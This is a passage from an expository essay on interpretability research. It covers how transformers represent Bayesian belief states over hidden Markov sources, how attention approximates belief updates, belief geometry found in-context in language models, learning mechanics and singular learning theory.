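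The theory doesn't require these beliefs to be readable by linear regression. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the same source perfectly but does not store the beliefs linearly. The linear storage in the trained network is therefore a discovery about training. The 2024 experiments did not intervene on the network, and they left open whether it contains anything like a circuit for updating beliefs.

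### How attention approximates the update

Belief updating is naturally sequential, because each new belief depends on the previous one. An attention layer instead combines all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 update beliefs despite this constraint.

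They found that attention treats each token as separate evidence. It starts from the belief of someone who has observed nothing and adds a correction for each token, with smaller corrections for tokens further back. In one network, the theory implied that the correction should shrink to 55% of its size with each step back. The attention weights closely matched this rate and hardly depended on which letters the tokens were.

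The same recipe applies to the two-state source. On its own, an *a* raises the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.8, a correction of 0.3, and a *b* lowers it by 0.3. Each step back in the sequence multiplies a correction by 0.8, because the source may have switched since then.

| Sequence | Sum of separate corrections | Exact belief in A |
|---|---|---|
| *aab* | 0.5 + 0.192 + 0.24 − 0.3 = 0.63 | 0.56 |
| *aaa* | 0.5 + 0.192 + 0.24 + 0.3 = 1.23 | 0.95 |

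The second sum is greater than 1, so it can't be a probability. The recipe counts the same evidence more than once, since three *a*s in a row are less surprising than three independent ones. Something after attention has to correct this. In the trained networks, the states just after attention formed a different fractal from the true beliefs, and the sum of corrections predicts that fractal well. The units after attention then stretched and compressed it into the right shape. Piotrowski and colleagues give a formula for the attention stage but not for the later correction.

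Their account also predicts that a transformer needs more than one attention head for some sources. If a source rarely stays in the same state, a letter is evidence for its state now and against that state one step later, so the corrections should alternate in sign. A single head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative, but two heads with opposite effects can. Networks with one head did represent such sources incompletely and predict them worse, and adding a second head solved the problem. The formula matched best when the letters were only moderately informative about the state. The letters of the 2024 Mess3 source are more informative, so it lies outside that range.

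Other small transformers compute cruder beliefs. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) describes 45 networks in which attention averages two tokens. The correct belief has five possible values, but the networks' belief after attention has only three, which reflect the direction of the evidence but not its amount.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives yet another description. A one-layer transformer trained on a source with three hidden states behaved like a predictor with a fixed window. Attention gathers the last few symbols, and the output weights closely match the best linear prediction from the last eight. This account doesn't require a belief state. However, the two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because in both, attention adds up contributions from recent tokens, and for many sources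 old symbols matter so little that a window loses almost nothing. Their predictions would differ on sources where a distant symbol still matters. Dai and colleagues also compared 12 language models with known prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov sources, and no single method matched the models throughout.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, 2025) reports small transformers whose probabilities for hidden states are within about a thousandth of a bit of the exact ones. Computational mechanics can explain why such a network must distinguish between certain pasts, but neither the theory nor the network's accuracy shows which circuit does this.

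### Sources with several parts

A text has a topic, a tone, a grammatical structure and much else at once. If each of these were a hidden variable, the number of joint states would soon exceed the size of any network's internal state, as the 2024 paper acknowledged. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with five independent sources, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. At every step, the five outputs together determined one of 432 tokens, and nothing in the tokens showed that there were five sources.

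A joint belief about all five sources takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to represent, but if the sources are independent, five separate beliefs hold the same information in 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network was large enough to use many more dimensions but used about ten, and it kept the five beliefs in separate parts of its internal state. When the sources were not quite independent, networks still learned the separate beliefs first, with some loss of accuracy, and only later added dimensions for the information those beliefs left out.

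In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this to sources that respond to each other. They proved that any process that produces pairs of symbols can be described as two interacting agents. This theorem has the same gap as a proof of universality, so their experiments are more informative. Linear regression recovered a separate belief about each agent almost perfectly. When they replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implies. This is causal evidence that the 2024 study lacked, although such replacements did not work well for some of the other processes they tried.

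### From synthetic data towards language

Everything so far concerns networks trained on artificial sources. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) used six ordinary language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, without further training. They gave each model a prompt of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q ...", generated by one of 40 hidden Markov sources. Thirty of the sources were new, so the models had probably not seen them in training. Each model therefore had to infer from the prompt both how the source behaved and which state the source was probably in.

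At the best layer, linear regression explained between 83% and 99% of the variance in the correct beliefs, depending on the model and source. A high figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the regression also did surprisingly well on some sequences whose symbols were independent of one another. The regression's advantage on the real sequences tended to be largest for the sources where the theory predicts it should be, which is more convincing. For two of the four families of source, the internal states also contained more information about the beliefs than the next-symbol probabilities do.

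Balcells and colleagues then changed the part of the internal state that encodes the belief, doing so at the last ten positions. When they did this in the later layers, the model's prediction shifted to the one that the new belief implies, and was sometimes more accurate than the unmodified model's prediction from its own prompt. Inserting an arbitrary belief did not have this effect. The interventions might work only through the part of the belief that determines the next symbol, and the researchers say they have not resolved whether the rest influences later predictions. They also chose sources that the models could predict well.

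A prompt of Fs and Qs is not language, but real text is harder to test because nobody knows its hidden states, so there is no correct belief to compare with. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, got around this by adding a known hidden variable to text. While one language model wrote ordinary-looking documents, he pushed its internal state in one of eight directions at each token. The directions formed a ring, and the direction of the push usually stayed the same from one token to the next but occasionally changed to a neighbouring one. He then trained a small transformer on the documents.

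Linear regression explained 49% of the variance in the correct belief about the current direction. In a second network, trained on documents in which the push could jump to any direction, it explained 41%. Most of the 49% therefore comes from recognising the effect of each push in recent text, and only about eight percentage points seem to come from having learned how the hidden variable moves. As the theory predicts, this difference disappeared in the part of each document before the first change of direction. The result supports the theory, but it also shows that the effect can be weak when the hidden variable is only one of many things that shape a text.

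In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for belief states in Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary web text. He looked for groups of features whose joint activity fills a triangle or tetrahedron, the shapes that beliefs about three or four hidden states would form. Such a shape can also arise if each feature responds to a different kind of text, so he tested whether the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group.

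Of 13 candidate groups, five passed on at least one of two sets of samples. Levinson writes that none of three random comparison groups passed, but writes in a caption in the same paper that one did. Only one candidate also responded well to interventions. Its corners seem to correspond to first, second and third person, but the second-person corner was hard to recognise even in unmodified text. He calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right. The theory has not yet predicted in advance what researchers should find for natural language, as it did for Mess3.

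### A mechanics of training

Computational mechanics derives internal states from the data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a different theory, of how training produces a network, is already emerging, and they propose to call it learning mechanics. They write that the first theoretical questions about neural networks concerned expressivity, and that the field has since moved from studying what is possible to studying what actually happens.

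They compare training to the motion of an object, where the weights are its position and the optimiser's changes are the effect of forces. As evidence, they point to simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, to limits such as infinite width that make the equations easier, and to simple laws that relate a model's average error to its size and the amount of data. They note that every weight and activation can be measured, so the obstacle is complexity rather than lack of access. Recording every transistor of the 6502 led to the same conclusion.

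Learning mechanics would mostly describe aggregate quantities, much as the theory of gases describes pressure and temperature but not the path of each molecule. It might predict how much error will fall as a model gets larger, but not whether a particular network adds with the "clock" or the "pizza" algorithm. Simon and colleagues accept this division of labour. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and hope that each will help the other. They also expect their theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks. So even if they are right that there will be a theory of deep learning, it may not be the dynamical theory of individual trained networks that others say is missing.

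### The shape of the loss

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, might connect the two levels. It describes how the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, changes when the weights move slightly away from a solution. For example, two solutions might each depend on one weight w and be equally accurate at its best value, 0. Moving w away from 0 adds w² to the loss in the first solution and w⁴ in the second. If we allow an extra loss of up to 0.0001, w can lie anywhere within 0.01 of 0 in the first and within 0.1 in the second, so the second solution occupies ten times as much of the space of weights.

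The theory summarises this with a number λ, the learning coefficient. Apart from a possible logarithmic factor, the volume of weights with an extra loss below ε shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε approaches zero. Here λ is 1/2 for the first solution and 1/4 for the second. For an idealised learner that weighs all possible weights by Bayes' rule, solutions compete approximately on

nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of examples and L is the loss per example. The lowest total wins. Suppose a rough solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and a more accurate one has L = 0.09 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples the totals are 1,092 and 1,361, so the rough solution wins. With 100,000 examples they are 10,115 and 9,576, and the accurate one wins. The theory therefore predicts sudden changes from one kind of solution to another as the data increase.

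λ might also carry information about mechanism. In networks compiled from programs, for example, the weights for superfluous parts of a program can vary freely, which makes the loss flatter in those directions. Daniel Murfet and Will Troiani showed in 2025, for Turing machines embedded in a continuous space of noisy machines, that two programs for the same function can have differently shaped surroundings. A Bayesian learner could then prefer one procedure to another even though their outputs are identical.

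The evidence from trained networks is more indirect. In 2024, Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ repeatedly while training small transformers, and used its rises and plateaus to divide training into stages. In a small language model, these stages roughly matched its progress from learning common pairs of tokens to learning longer phrases, and then to continuing a pattern from earlier in the text. This suggests that the geometry can show *when* a mechanism forms. But many different mechanisms could have the same λ, so λ alone can't identify the mechanism. It is also unclear how far results about the idealised learner apply to an ordinary optimiser, which follows one path through the weights instead of comparing all of them.

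### Circuits without an explanation

Some computer scientists doubt that anyone will ever understand trained networks in detail. They think a large network is more like an enormous circuit than a program, and a circuit can give the right answers without following any general method. For example, some circuit determines whether each program of up to 1,000 bits halts, because it can contain a table of the answers, though no general method could fill in that table. This circuit would be far too large to build, but the pessimists suspect that some compact circuits also do remarkable things for reasons that depend on mathematics centuries ahead of ours, or that have no short explanation. Training is an automated search for whatever works, and they see no reason why everything it finds should be explicable. This worries them particularly because language models also learn from their prompts, and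 the part of the model that does this learning is the hardest to understand.

One reply is that Turing machines are only one of many ways to think about computation. They turned out to be a poor guide to neural networks, but this doesn't show that every other approach will fail. Another approach might replace exact worst-case guarantees with probability, smooth approximation and the geometry of the loss, as singular learning theory does.

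This reply removes one reason for pessimism but doesn't supply a theory. The pessimistic argument also has a gap, because training may not find the circuits that have no short explanation. The experiments with Fs and Qs bear directly on this because they study what language models learn from a prompt, and a theory from outside machine learning predicted part of what researchers found inside the models. Both sides may also be right about different parts of the same network, and nobody yet knows how much of a language model's computation fits each view.
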